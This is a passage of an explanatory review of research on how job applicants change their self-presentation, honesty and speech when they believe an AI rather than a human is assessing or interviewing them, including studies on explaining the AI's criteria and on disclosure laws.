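The experiment with the imaginary college application (Study 1), which produced the d of 0.44 for analytical self-ratings, was better controlled. Participants didn't know what task they would face, so they had no reason to think that analysis would suit it. They also rated themselves as less intuitive for the AI than for the human (4.20 against 4.82 out of 7, d = −0.43). The two ratings were separate, so people could have rated themselves high on both. A general wish to look better would have raised both ratings, so participants seem to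 have been aiming at something more specific.

Goergen and colleagues also asked these participants how much their assessor would emphasise analytical qualities over intuitive ones. The average rating was 5.79 for the AI and 4.19 for the human, a difference of d = 1.23. Participants' beliefs about the two assessors therefore differed far more than their self-descriptions did.

To estimate how much of the effect passed through this belief, the researchers used a *mediation analysis*, which multiplies two links. The AI assessor raised the belief by 1.61 points, and each extra point of belief went with a rise of 0.18 in analytical self-ratings:

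1.61 × 0.18 ≈ 0.3

The belief could thus account for about 0.3 of the 0.41-point gap between the groups. But this assumes that the belief influenced the self-descriptions. Analytical people might be more likely to think that an AI values analysis, which would produce the same link even if no one tailored their self-description.

The effect is well replicated. In four similar experiments with 1,424 people, some about colleges and some about jobs, effect sizes (d) ranged from 0.22 to 0.72. In another experiment (Study 2), 1,166 Americans from a representative sample imagined applying for a job, and d was 0.30.

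### Who would get through?

Study 3 included the group who first described themselves with no assessor in mind. Among the 1,138 people who completed both sessions, the average analytical rating in the first session was 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human and 5.85 with an AI. The human assessor raised ratings by 0.18 points (d = 0.19) and the AI by 0.43 points (d = 0.45).

Participants who described themselves once for an AI assessor and once for a human assessor averaged 6.00 for the AI and 5.52 for the human (d = 0.41). The order of the assessors had no detectable effect on the size of this shift.

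Participants also gave themselves lower ratings with the AI for creativity, risk-taking, attention to ethical and social considerations, and effort. Most of these differences fit the idea that people think an AI favors careful analysts, but the lower effort ratings don't, since people are unlikely to expect an AI to reward laziness. Some participants may have cared less about impressing the AI, which would also fit the shorter answers that Langer and colleagues' participants recorded for software.

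To show how this could affect hiring, Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who accepts anyone whose average self-rating for being analytical is above 6. Under that rule, 27% of all participants would be accepted if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. The 27% is a share of all participants, not the share of AI-selected applicants who would be wrongly chosen. It also assumes that the employer selects people by their self-ratings on a single quality and takes those ratings at face value.

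It also assumes that the employer has a place for everyone who passes. Suppose three applicants rate themselves 5.2, 5.8 and 6.3 for a human, and each adds 0.4 for an AI. Their ratings become 5.6, 6.2 and 6.7, so the second applicant now passes a cut-off of 6. But if there is one job and it goes to the applicant with the highest rating, the third applicant gets it either way. That outcome can change only if some applicants adjust more than others, which is likely in practice, but the average shift doesn't measure those differences.

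A cut-off of 6 is also close to the average rating, so a small shift moves many people past it. The researchers found similar patterns with other cut-offs. But people don't rate themselves identically from week to week, so some would cross any cut-off by chance. The 27% is best read as an illustration of how a moderate shift can matter. It can't predict what would happen at a real employer, or whether the people who got through would do the job well.

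### Does the belief cause the change?

In later studies, Goergen and colleagues replaced the ratings with a ranking task. Participants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The researchers truthfully told them that their performance would decide whether they could join an exclusive pool of research participants.

The score is the sum of the positions of the four analytical attributes, and it ranges from 10 (all four at the top) to 26 (all four at the bottom), with 18 as an even balance. Nobody can claim everything in this task, because moving one attribute up pushes another down. In the first study to use it, with 1,789 people, the median score was 18 for a human assessor and 16 for an algorithm. A score of 16 is what someone would get by alternating between the two kinds of attribute, starting with an analytical one (1 + 3 + 5 + 7).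 The effect was small, equivalent to a d of roughly 0.2, and didn't depend on whether people thought the position called for analytical skills.

Three more studies used the same task and added a third group that also faced an AI but received an extra instruction or a different description of the process. A lower score means that participants presented themselves as more analytical.

| What was different for the third group | People | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
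|---|---|---|---|---|
| They considered why their expectations of the AI might be wrong | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| They wrote down why the AI might focus on emotion and intuition | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| A human would make the final decision | 2,330 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

The first instruction asked people to think about what the algorithm would focus on, then write down why it might be good at the opposite, without mentioning analysis or emotion. In a pretest with different people, this lowered the belief that the AI prioritised analysis from 5.55 to 5.19 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for a human assessor. In the main study, people given this instruction presented themselves as less analytical than others facing the AI, and about as analytical as those facing a human.

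In the second, blunter instruction, participants read that the idea that algorithms can't process emotion was "a misjudgment" and were asked to give a reason why the algorithm might focus on emotions and intuitions. This reversed the effect. They presented themselves as slightly *less* analytical than people with a human assessor did, apparently to match what they now thought the algorithm valued.

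These experiments are better evidence for the role of the belief than the mediation analysis, because the researchers changed the belief instead of only measuring it. They still have two weaknesses. First, more people dropped out of the groups with a writing task. In the first study, 196 dropped out of that group, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two, and in the second study 144 did, compared with 31 and 34. The people who stayed may have been more patient, or more at ease with words and feelings. Second, nobody wrote a similar passage about a human assessor, so writing about emotion might itself lead people to rank emotional qualities higher, whoever is judging.

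The last study in the table copied a common arrangement in which an AI assesses applicants in the early stages and a human makes the final decision. This roughly halved the gap but didn't close it. That makes sense, because an applicant who has to get past an AI to reach a human still has a reason to please the AI.

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, a magazine article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reprinted, advises employers to train recruiters to compensate for any remaining shift in applicants' behavior. This would be difficult, since a recruiter can't tell from an average shift how much a particular applicant has adjusted. Employers could instead publish what the AI actually assesses. In an experiment that the University of Georgia describes, explaining this to participants reduced exaggeration.

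### What applicants say they do

A rating scale leaves out most of what an applicant can adjust in an interview, such as facial expression, voice and choice of words. Sakib and colleagues collected accounts of all three from people who had taken one-way interviews. These applicants often didn't know whether an AI, a person or both would judge their recordings.

Deliberately using keywords was a common tactic, mentioned in 41 Reddit entries and by nine of the 17 interviewees. Some people memorised answers and practised the pronunciation. One interviewee said she had planned her interview "like a hackathon", with "Calm face, solid voice, keywords on cue", because the system couldn't ask follow-up questions. Another simplified his answers because he felt the system couldn't handle nuance. A third, who isn't a native English speaker, said he puts on an American accent for tools like these.

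All of these people were adapting to what they thought a machine could detect. Most of their tactics would fit Goergen and colleagues' findings, but some applicants described forcing smiles, which exaggerates the emotional side that participants in the experiments played down for an AI. Perhaps people expect an AI to reward whatever it can measure, which might be logic on a questionnaire and the width of a smile on camera.

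Applicants disagree about whether smiling helps in an AI interview. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an interview with a chatbot in which there was "no point in smiling or trying to break the ice". It passes on advice to be especially descriptive instead, so that the system can pick up what a human interviewer might read in an applicant's face. An applicant who follows this advice will prepare differently from one who thinks the software counts smiles, and neither is likely to know who is right.

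Several of Sakib and colleagues' interviewees complained that they didn't know how to present themselves to an AI interviewer. One kept wondering during his first AI interview whether to smile, whether to look away from the camera now and then, and whether he should have dressed formally. Others couldn't decide whether to use keywords for an algorithm or speak naturally for a person who might watch later. An interviewee with ADHD spent more time preparing how to act than how to answer.

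Some people ask one AI what another one looks for. In *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026), a job seeker describes asking ChatGPT which keywords it would look for if it were filling a particular job. She was trying to get past software that screens applications, but an applicant could prepare for an AI interview in the same way. ChatGPT's answer can only be a guess at the settings an employer has chosen. Her idea may still have merit, since AI evaluators favour applications written by certain AI models, regardless of the candidate's quality, according to *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026).

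Sakib and colleagues' material shows the range of tactics applicants try, but not how common each is. They chose forums about jobs and hiring, where people often go to trade tips. Strategic self-presentation made up about 38% of the relevant material on a forum about interviews, but only 11% on one for people fed up with work. The interviewees came through American universities, and most were students. People's explanations of their own success are also unreliable. One Reddit user noticed that employers called back after the user started polishing the wording of answers with AI, but those applications may have differed in other ways too.

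### How people talk and write for an AI

Two experiments recorded what people did when they thought an AI was judging them, instead of asking how they would describe themselves. In *Speech production under uncertainty* (2023), Liu, Wei and colleagues gave 134 college students a mock job interview online. Each student believed the evaluator would be a human recruiter, an AI system, or an AI system with a humanlike interface. The experiment varied the supposed evaluator, although the article's title refers to an "AI interviewer".

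Students who expected the plain AI to evaluate them felt more uncertain than those who expected a human. They also felt less *social presence*, the sense of being with somebody, and articulated their words faster. Liu and colleagues linked the weaker social presence to faster speech and fewer silent pauses.

This could make an applicant sound more fluent, which might help her with either kind of assessor. But the students may not have been trying to please the AI. People pause in conversation partly to see how a listener is reacting, and they have less reason to when nobody seems to be there. Nerves can also make people talk faster. So some changes in an applicant's behaviour may have nothing to do with what she thinks the AI wants, and correcting her beliefs about its criteria wouldn't remove them.

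In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) asked 208 Americans to write captions for 20 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a vendor squeezing oranges. Half expected ChatGPT to judge their captions, and half expected a graduate student to. Everybody knew that the captions should be interesting, effortful and accurate, and that each one in the top 30% for its photograph would earn a dollar. There was no interview, and the AI's only role was to judge the captions.

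| | ChatGPT as judge | Human as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a caption, in characters | 251 | 229 |
| Average time per caption, in seconds | 85 | 94 |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| Average grade from ChatGPT, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Average grade from human graders, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

People who expected ChatGPT to judge their captions wrote more, in less time, and pasted in text about twice as often. ChatGPT and human graders then marked every caption. ChatGPT gave higher marks to captions written for a human. The human graders slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT, but these were longer, and among captions of the same length they also gave higher marks to the ones written for a human. The extra pasting didn't explain the lower quality, since captions with pasted text tended to get better marks from humans.

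Almog and colleagues suspect that participants kept their captions short for human graders because they assumed that people like concise writing. If so, they were wrong, because an extra 100 characters was associated with about one more point from the human graders and only half a point from ChatGPT. Participants could therefore misjudge what a human rewards as well as what an AI rewards, even with the criteria in front of them.

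Motivation may also have played a part. Participants with a human judge said a high score would make them happier (4.41 out of 5, against 4.09 with ChatGPT). They may have taken more care because they wanted a person's approval, a form of social image concern. The pasting has a similar explanation, since a human might think less of someone who got help from a chatbot. Almog and colleagues didn't ask participants what they believed each judge preferred, so the experiment can't separate these motives from a calculated attempt to score well.

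### Are these beliefs changing?

The belief that an AI cares only about logic may date from when most people knew computers as calculators and search engines. Chatbots now make jokes, express sympathy and ask about people's days. An applicant who has spent an evening talking to one about her divorce might not expect an AI interviewer to ignore feelings.

Attitudes to AI in general shifted after ChatGPT appeared. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected nearly 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. They used language models to score how human and how warm each metaphor made AI seem. Over that period, the share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34% and the warmth score by 41%, while perceived competence fell by 8%. Americans became more likely to compare AI to a friend, a teacher or an assistant, and less likely to compare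 it to a computer or a search engine.

But these people were explaining how AI works, and nobody asked them how an AI would choose between job applicants. They could think of it as a friendly assistant and still expect it to score them mechanically. In a German study by Wuttke and colleagues, people interviewed by an AI rated it well for politeness and impartiality, and lower for compassion, though still above the middle of the scale. The interviews were for a survey rather than a job, so these ratings don't show what people would expect from an AI assessor either.

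Before their experiment, Goergen and colleagues measured how much participants in a representative sample knew about AI, how they felt about it and how often they used it. None of these made a detectable difference to the effect, but age did. The effect was stronger among younger people and no longer detectable among those over about 62. Younger people probably use chatbots more, so if familiarity wore the belief away, the effect should be weaker among them. However, the researchers tested many other links, so the one with age could be a fluke.

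Experience with chatbots can also make an interview system seem more mechanical. In 31 Reddit entries and six interviews from Sakib and colleagues' study, applicants described expecting something like a conversation with ChatGPT but usually getting a fixed list of questions. One interviewee had hoped the system would adapt to her answers and found that it "just blindly followed the list". After an interview like that, an applicant may go into the next one even more convinced that keywords are what count. A conversational AI interviewer that responds to the applicant's answers might leave a different impression.

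Researchers could find out whether this belief fades by repeating Study 1 every year with the same questions, and by asking people about the AI they expect to meet in an interview instead of AI in general. If it fades, applicants won't necessarily describe themselves more accurately. When Goergen and colleagues prompted people to think that the AI might value emotion, those people presented themselves as more intuitive than they did for a human. Applicants who come to see AI as warm may start exaggerating their empathy instead of their logic.

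## Does explaining the AI's criteria make applicants more honest?

Employers rarely tell applicants what an AI interviewer assesses, so applicants have to guess. Explaining the criteria could end the guessing, but applicants might use the explanation to fake more effectively. In Levashina and Campion's model, an explanation could increase or decrease faking, because knowing what the questions are meant to assess makes applicants better able to fake, while feeling fairly treated should make them less willing to.

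The most direct experiments suggest that a short explanation leads applicants to make up less. They all concern an AI assessor, not an AI interviewer. Applicants recorded answers to preset questions, and only the description of the assessor varied.

### The same interview with three different judges

In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Akshat Lakhiwal, Che-Wei Liu, Hillol Bala and Hung-Yue Suen asked 466 people to apply online for an imaginary management job. One question asked for an example of a complex task they had explained to others, and another asked what they would do about a mistake that nobody else had noticed. Participants had 90 seconds to prepare each answer and up to 90 seconds to record it. They were paid $2 and could earn $4 more by performing well.

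Before the interview, 161 people read that a human would evaluate their recording, 153 read that an AI would, and 152 read that an AI would, along with an explanation of how it worked. The last group learned that the system would look at facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate them on teamwork, job-related abilities, work style and personality (Melancon, 2026, *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?*, University of Georgia news article).

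After the interview, everyone rated how much they had invented and how much they had honestly promoted themselves, on scales from 1 to 7. They also rated their stress before and after it. The table shows how far the two AI groups differed from the group with a human judge, after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics.

| | Unexplained AI | Explained AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | +0.45 | −0.06 |
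| Honest self-promotion | −0.45 | −0.04 |
| Stress | +0.48 | +0.05 |

People judged by an AI that didn't explain its criteria made more things up, promoted their real strengths less and felt more stressed than people judged by a human. When the AI's criteria were explained, people judged by it did not differ detectably from those judged by a human on any of these measures.

Even so, most people admitted to making up very little. The average was 1.51 with the explained AI and about 2.05 with the unexplained one, where 1 is the lowest possible answer. The half-point difference could mean that many people embellished slightly more, or that a few made up whole stories. The average would also rise by half a point if one applicant in ten went from 1 to 6 and the rest stayed the same.

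The questionnaire also covered only outright invention, such as telling fictional stories or borrowing other people's experiences. An applicant who stretched five minutes of shouting into half an hour might not have counted that as invention. The explanation may have affected this milder exaggeration differently.

Lakhiwal's team argues that applicants have a fair idea of what a human evaluator expects because the two share social norms. When an AI's criteria are unexplained, applicants lack that knowledge, so they become anxious and try whatever might work. According to Melancon, participants told the researchers that they had to embellish to do well in such an unpredictable situation.

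The fall in honest self-promotion doesn't quite fit that description, since people who try everything should also mention their real strengths more. Perhaps they didn't know which strengths were relevant, or were too nervous to think of good examples. The wording of the questions may also have contributed. People in the AI groups were asked whether they had made sure "the AI-based algorithm" was aware of their skills, and some may have doubted that an algorithm can be aware of anything. But the group that received an explanation of the AI answered the same questions without a similar fall, so the wording can't fully explain the result unless the explanation also removed that doubt.

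### Human judges, longer explanations and higher pay

An explanation might calm applicants whether an AI or a human is judging them. To test this, the researchers recruited 259 more people, told them all that a human would judge them, and gave about half of them the explanation used for the AI. Those who got the explanation felt they understood the process slightly better, but it had no detectable effect on how much they invented, promoted themselves or felt stressed. If anything, they invented slightly more (by 0.18 standard deviations), but this could easily be chance.

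This supports the idea that the explanation helps by reducing uncertainty specific to AI. But the explanation did little to improve people's understanding of the human judge, so the comparison can't show what a more informative explanation would do. *From Opacity to Transparency* cites a study by Klehe and colleagues (2008), who found that telling applicants what a structured interview assesses improved both their performance and the interview's validity. So applicants may have something useful to learn even when the judge is human.

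The original explanation might also have been too vague to help anybody cheat. The researchers gave another 160 people a version that emphasized scoring more. It said the AI used hundreds of interviews as a baseline, predicted a score for communication skills, body language and personality, and ranked the applicants. Their average for invention was 1.66, not detectably different from the 1.51 with the original explanation and still 0.40 below the average with the unexplained AI. This is some evidence that a fuller description doesn't encourage faking. However, the researchers recruited these people separately, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

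For another 291 people, the possible bonus was $12 instead of $4. Invention still averaged higher when the AI's criteria were unexplained (1.86) than when they were explained (1.48), and the larger bonus didn't detectably increase invention in either group. But $12 is a small reward compared with a job, and this check had no group with a human judge.

### Applying for paid work

The experiment with the $50 writing job tested the explanation with more at stake. The 398 applicants had earned $3 for a short piece of writing before choosing to apply, and they knew that 100 people would get the job. Each applicant read one of four randomly assigned notices, which named a human or an AI as the judge, with or without an explanation. Human ratings of the interviews decided who got the job, whichever notice the applicants had read.

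The table shows how much, on average, raters thought applicants had invented. The other figures are differences from the group that had a human judge and no explanation.

| | Human, unexplained | Human, explained | AI, unexplained | AI, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention according to raters | 2.92 | 2.91 | 3.55 | 3.05 |
| Invention according to applicants, in points | – | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.08 |
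| Change in stress, in points | – | +0.02 | +0.87 | +0.16 |
| Rated interview performance, in standard deviations | – | −0.10 | −0.41 | −0.16 |

The results closely match those of the first experiment. Invention and stress were again highest when the AI's criteria were not explained, and explaining them removed most of both. Explaining the human judge's criteria again made almost no difference. Although invention differed between conditions, most applicants again said they hardly did it.

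Raters who watched the videos tended to see less embellishment from applicants who had received the explanation of the AI. This makes it less likely that the explanation only changed what applicants were willing to admit on the questionnaire. But raters could have mistaken nerves for lying, because applicants with the unexplained AI were by far the most stressed, and a nervous person can sound evasive while telling the truth.

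The content analysis was too weakly related to applicants' self-reported fabrication to settle this. Two separate experiments showing the same pattern are better evidence. The repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation, although it can't correct a flaw in the questionnaire.

Human raters also thought that applicants performed worse when they expected the unexplained AI. The explanation reduced this gap by a little over half, though that improvement could be chance (p < 0.10). The effect was clearer when raters compared the interview with the applicant's earlier writing, where they judged applicants with the explained AI to be 0.44 standard deviations more able than those with the unexplained one. An explanation may therefore help applicants show what they can do, even if few of them would have lied without it.

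### When someone scores the answers

The second main experiment tested whether the people choosing candidates benefit from this honesty. The researchers recruited 932 evaluators, two for each of the 466 recordings from the first experiment. One evaluator saw only the video, and the other also saw an AI's score. This AI assessed the recordings to advise the human evaluator and had not asked the applicants any questions.

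According to Melancon, evaluators who had no AI scores tended to mark down applicants who had embellished and to give their highest ratings to those who seemed authentic. This is surprising, since observers are usually poor at spotting faking. The evaluators may have been reacting to another difference between the groups, such as stress or a lack of convincing real examples. Either way, applicants who expected an unexplained AI did worse with human evaluators, so their extra embellishment didn't help them.

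The AI's scores were a different matter. The researchers used a commercial system that analysed facial expressions to produce an "affinity" score out of 100. According to the provider, the score reflects how polite, compassionate, cooperative and trustworthy a person is. The averages were:

- 56.82 for applicants who expected a human judge;
- 61.37 for those who expected an unexplained AI;
- 56.80 for those who expected an explained AI.

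The group that admitted to the most invention got the highest score on a scale meant to reflect trustworthiness. The difference was small (d of about 0.2) and only just statistically significant. It doesn't show that the system rewarded lying, because the comparison is between groups, not between liars and honest people. Perhaps anxious applicants smiled more. But a system that analyzes only faces can't be used to check whether a story like the one about the drunken guest is true.

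*From Opacity to Transparency* reports in its abstract that evaluators who saw the AI scores relied on them and gave less weight to their own judgement. Psychologists call this tendency to stay close to a given number anchoring. The scores didn't distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones, so seeing them weakened whatever ability evaluators had to tell the two apart. The explanation still made applicants more honest, but it did less to improve evaluators' ratings of them.

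An employer that explains its AI but keeps a score like this could therefore put honest applicants at a disadvantage. Suppose the hotel applicant reads the explanation, relaxes and tells the small true story, while another applicant invents a drunken guest and smiles throughout. A recruiter working alone might notice the lie, but one looking at a high affinity score is less likely to. Applicants who lose out this way may invent more next time, and a study of a single interview can't detect that.

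### Would published criteria invite gaming?

Many employers keep their criteria secret because they expect applicants to exploit them. The affinity scores are a small test of this. Applicants judged by the explained AI knew it would look at their facial expressions, which gave them a reason to smile more. Yet their average score was almost the same as for applicants with a human judge. But applicants apparently weren't told which expressions or keywords would earn points. An employer that published its exact scoring rules would give them much more information to exploit.

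*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) analyses that more extreme case with an economic model. An employer pays a fixed wage and wants to hire talented applicants, but can't observe talent directly. Its algorithm uses two clues. One is a qualification, such as a degree, which improves anyone's work and is easier for talented people to get. The other is a trait, such as wearing glasses, which doesn't improve anyone's work but is more common among talented people. Anyone can acquire this trait at almost no cost.

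Suppose a hiring algorithm rewards both a relevant qualification and a trivial trait, such as wearing glasses. If the algorithm is secret, applicants know that the qualification matters, but they don't know which of many trivial traits to copy. If the employer publishes the algorithm, everyone puts on glasses, and the employer learns nothing from them. Employers fear this kind of gaming, but it also means that talented applicants can no longer stand out by wearing glasses, so they may have to earn the qualification instead.

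Wang and colleagues write the value of an employee's work as

W = α (if talented) + β (if qualified)

and assume that 0 < β < R < α, where R is the wage. A talented employee is therefore worth hiring even without the qualification, and an untalented one isn't worth hiring even with it.

The result depends on the cost of the qualification, as an invented example shows. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants are talented, and 80% of the talented ones and 20% of the others wear glasses. The wage is 100, talent is worth 160 and the qualification is worth 40. Getting qualified costs a talented applicant 40 and anyone else 120.

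With a secret algorithm, nobody bothers to get qualified. A talented applicant has an 80% chance of wearing the right glasses, which is worth 80 on average, while paying 40 to be sure of the job would leave her with only 60. The employer hires the 50 people with glasses, of whom 40 are talented, and gains

40 × (160 − 100) + 10 × (0 − 100) = 1,400

Once the employer publishes the algorithm, glasses stop working and all 50 talented applicants get qualified. The others don't, because they would have to spend 120 to earn 100. The employer hires exactly the people it wants and gains

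50 × (160 + 40 − 100) = 5,000

The first row of the table shows this case, and the other rows change only the cost of the qualification. The applicants' gain is their total wages minus what they spend on getting qualified.

| Cost of qualification (talented, others) | Hired if secret | Hired if published | Employer's gain, secret → published | Applicants' gain, secret → published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
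| 40, 120 | 40 talented, 10 others | 50 talented | 1,400 → 5,000 | 5,000 → 3,000 |
| 110, 150 | 40 talented, 10 others | Nobody | 1,400 → 0 | 5,000 → 0 |
| 5, 10 | 40 talented, 10 others | All 100 | 3,400 → 2,000 | 4,250 → 9,250 |

Publishing the criteria hurts the employer if the qualification is so hard to get that nobody gets it, or so easy that everybody does, because the employer loses the information from the glasses and gets nothing in return. Publishing helps the employer most when the qualification is worth the effort for talented applicants but not for others. The talented applicants may then be worse off, because they have to work for what their glasses used to get them. Both sides can gain if the qualification is moderately hard to get and improves people's work enough.

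Less obviously, Wang and colleagues also find that the better a secret clue predicts talent, the wider the range of costs over which publishing it is worthwhile for employers. A very good clue gives talented applicants little reason to get qualified, so giving it up can change their behaviour more. In part of that range, however, the qualification also has to be more valuable to make up for losing the clue. The later journal version, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, reports that the main conclusions hold in several extensions of the model.

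This is harder to apply to an interview. In the model, applicants can copy a trivial trait but can't fake the qualification, whereas in an interview they can claim experience they don't have. If an employer announces that its AI rewards calmness with angry customers, the hotel applicant can practise staying calm, or she can make up a story about another guest. Publishing criteria is safest when meeting them is easier than pretending to, as with a certificate the employer will check or a task the applicant has to perform during the interview.

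The model also assumes that the employer knows how applicants will respond and stops relying on a clue once everybody has copied it. A real hiring system might keep rewarding keywords long after applicants have learned them. In that case, publishing the criteria would cause the gaming that employers fear without giving talented applicants a reason to improve.

The experiments and the model therefore don't contradict each other. Lakhiwal's team gave people a general idea of how the AI worked, while Wang and colleagues consider what happens when applicants know everything about it. *From Opacity to Transparency* cites Langer and König's (2023) argument for a compromise, in which employers tell candidates enough to reassure them but not enough to help them game the system. Nobody has established how much employers should disclose to achieve this in a job interview.

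### What employers have to tell applicants

Some laws already require an explanation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis* applies to employers who ask applicants to record video interviews and use AI to analyse them. The employer must tell each applicant before the interview that AI may analyse the video, and must explain how the AI works and "what general types of characteristics it uses to evaluate applicants". This is close to what the explained group received in the experiments. The employer also needs the applicant's consent and must delete the video within 30 days if the applicant asks, according to *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

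This law is mainly about AI assessors. If an AI interviews applicants by telephone and a recruiter judges the transcript, the law may not apply, because there is no recorded video for an AI to analyse. The Illinois Human Rights Act could still cover these interviews. It requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in any employment decision, according to the J. J. Keller Compliance Network, which advises employers. The state still had to write rules on what the notice must contain.

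PsyPost (2026) mentions similar duties in New York City and the European Union. New York's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring. Employers must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use such a tool and which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. But an employer whose recruiters treat the AI's score as one consideration among several may conclude that the law doesn't apply. The experiment with 932 evaluators suggests that such a score can influence recruiters more than they intend.

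The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk. Employers who use one to help make decisions about people have to tell them it is being used. Someone who is badly affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it, but the explanation comes too late to change how she answered. A separate rule requires companies that build AI interviewers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless it is obvious.

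The Act's rules on high-risk hiring systems were originally due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027, which would give European employers up to 16 more months to comply.

### Is a bare notice the worst option?

A law that requires employers only to say that they use AI would put applicants in much the same position as the group that made up the most in the writing-job experiment. That group, which received only this notice, was also the most stressed and got the lowest ratings. *From Opacity to Transparency* cites Oostrom and colleagues (2024), who found that just telling applicants that an AI would evaluate them made them more anxious and made the process seem less fair. The Paderborn students who exaggerated most to a machine also didn't know its rules, but those rules were for catching lies rather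 than choosing the best candidate.

But these experiments compared a bare notice with an explanation or a human judge, never with telling applicants nothing. Applicants who are told nothing still wonder who is judging them, as the Equalture survey showed, and many suspect an algorithm. Saying nothing might therefore cause a weaker version of the same anxiety, or it might leave most people behaving as they would for a human. Even if it produced slightly more honest answers, applicants would lose the chance to object or to ask for another kind of interview.

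A bare notice was the worst option that Lakhiwal's team tested, but it doesn't always increase faking. Langer and colleagues' participants reported less deception after receiving one, perhaps because their study took place several years earlier or because no job was at stake.

The content of the explanation also matters. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership advises employers to say exactly what their AI evaluates and to make clear that it can value creativity and emotional intelligence. It says that few companies seem to do this, and that applicants swap theories in blogs and videos instead. But Goergen and colleagues' experiments suggest that if an employer follows this advice, applicants might exaggerate how empathetic they are instead of how logical they are, particularly if the AI doesn't really measure either.

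Applicants may also feel better informed than they are. *From Opacity to Transparency* describes work by Ostinelli and colleagues (2025), who found that merely expecting an explanation can give people a false sense that they understand an algorithm. In the hiring experiments, applicants rated how well they understood the process, but nobody tested whether they could predict what the AI would reward. If feeling informed is enough to calm applicants and lead them to make up less, employers might get more honest answers for a while even by giving a misleading explanation.

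A better test would compare telling applicants nothing with giving them a bare notice, a general explanation or the full scoring rules, and would include questions whose answers the researchers could check. It would also need an AI interviewer that responds to applicants, because follow-up questions can also reveal the criteria, as they did for Levashina and Campion's students. If an AI kept asking the hotel applicant how the guest felt, she might learn more about its criteria from those questions than from any notice she read beforehand.

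## Does the interviewer's face, voice or manner change what people say?

If people are franker with a machine because nobody is there to judge them, anything that makes the machine seem more like a person could make them less frank. Designers can give an AI interviewer a face or a voice, or have it joke or praise answers. Some of these features seem to make people more careful about how they come across, though most of the experiments are older than language models. In most of the studies below, a machine asked the questions and nobody scored the answers. Two of the studies involved real job applicants.

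### Politeness toward a computer

Students will probably judge a lesson more kindly when the teacher who gave it asks than when a stranger does. *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) tested whether people show computers the same courtesy. Thirty people worked with a text-based computer and then rated its performance, either on that computer, on an identical one or on paper. Those who gave their ratings on the same computer rated it more highly, and their ratings varied less. A second study of 30 people found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

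*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the text version, in which the computer taught each person 20 facts about American culture, gave a 12-question test and told everyone they had answered eight correctly. It also praised its own teaching, so the polite answer was obvious. It called itself "this computer", never "I", and had no face or voice. People who gave their ratings on the same computer averaged 5.6, and those who used the other one averaged 4.5, with only 10 people in each group.

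People who are polite in this way flatter the interviewer rather than themselves, but in both cases they treat the machine as if it had an opinion of its own. The theory that grew out of this research, Computers Are Social Actors, holds that people do this automatically, even when they know they are dealing with a machine.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at a Dutch university, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. She also suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected, and so were polite on both. Both of her averages are close to that of the original same-computer group, which fits that explanation, though ratings from different countries and decades are hard to compare. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tried a similar test with a robot and 107 people,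 and their data didn't support the theory either.

So there is little reason to expect people to be polite to every machine that asks them a question. Even when the theory was popular, people seem to have treated computers as a less important audience than other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants did more to engage or appease an interviewer they believed was human than one they believed was a computer. But a language model uses the word "I" and bases its replies on what people have told it, so experiments with plain desktop computers are not enough to show how people will treat a language model.

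### Faces and voices

A face seems to make people less candid. In *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?*, Lind and colleagues (2013) asked 235 people the same survey questions in one of four ways. One group talked to a human interviewer in person. Another heard only a recorded voice from a computer. The other two saw an animated face that spoke with the same voice, and the face moved more for one group than for the other. The questions covered topics such as alcohol, drugs, sex and religious attendance, according to *Beyond Likeability*.

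Lind and colleagues focused on the ten questions where answers to the human and to the voice alone differed. On most of these, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to either animated face. *Beyond Likeability* reports few if any differences between the animated faces and the human.

Choosing the questions this way probably exaggerates the advantage of the voice alone. Some of the ten differences may have arisen by chance, for example because the voice-only group happened to include a few more heavy drinkers. That group would then also appear franker than the groups that saw a face, even if the face had no effect.

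*Using computer automated systems to conduct personal interviews* (Pickard and Roster, 2020) reports a later experiment with a similar result. In it, 158 students answered open-ended questions about sensitive subjects, and trained judges rated how much the students revealed. Students interviewed by a voice without a face disclosed more than those interviewed by an animated or human interviewer, taken as one group. The experiment detected no difference between the animated and human interviewers, but with only about 50 students in each group, it could have missed a modest one.

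A voice alone doesn't seem to have the same effect as a face. In both experiments on faces, people were most open with a machine that spoke but had no face, and students in Zurich cheated about as much with a recorded voice as on a form. But neither experiment on faces included a text-only version. In Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau's study, graduates were franker on a web form than with an automated voice.

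Automation keeps at least some of its benefit when the interviewer has a face. All of Gratch and colleagues' participants saw the same animated woman, but those who believed a computer controlled her managed their impressions less than those who believed a person did.

### A chatbot that follows the conversation

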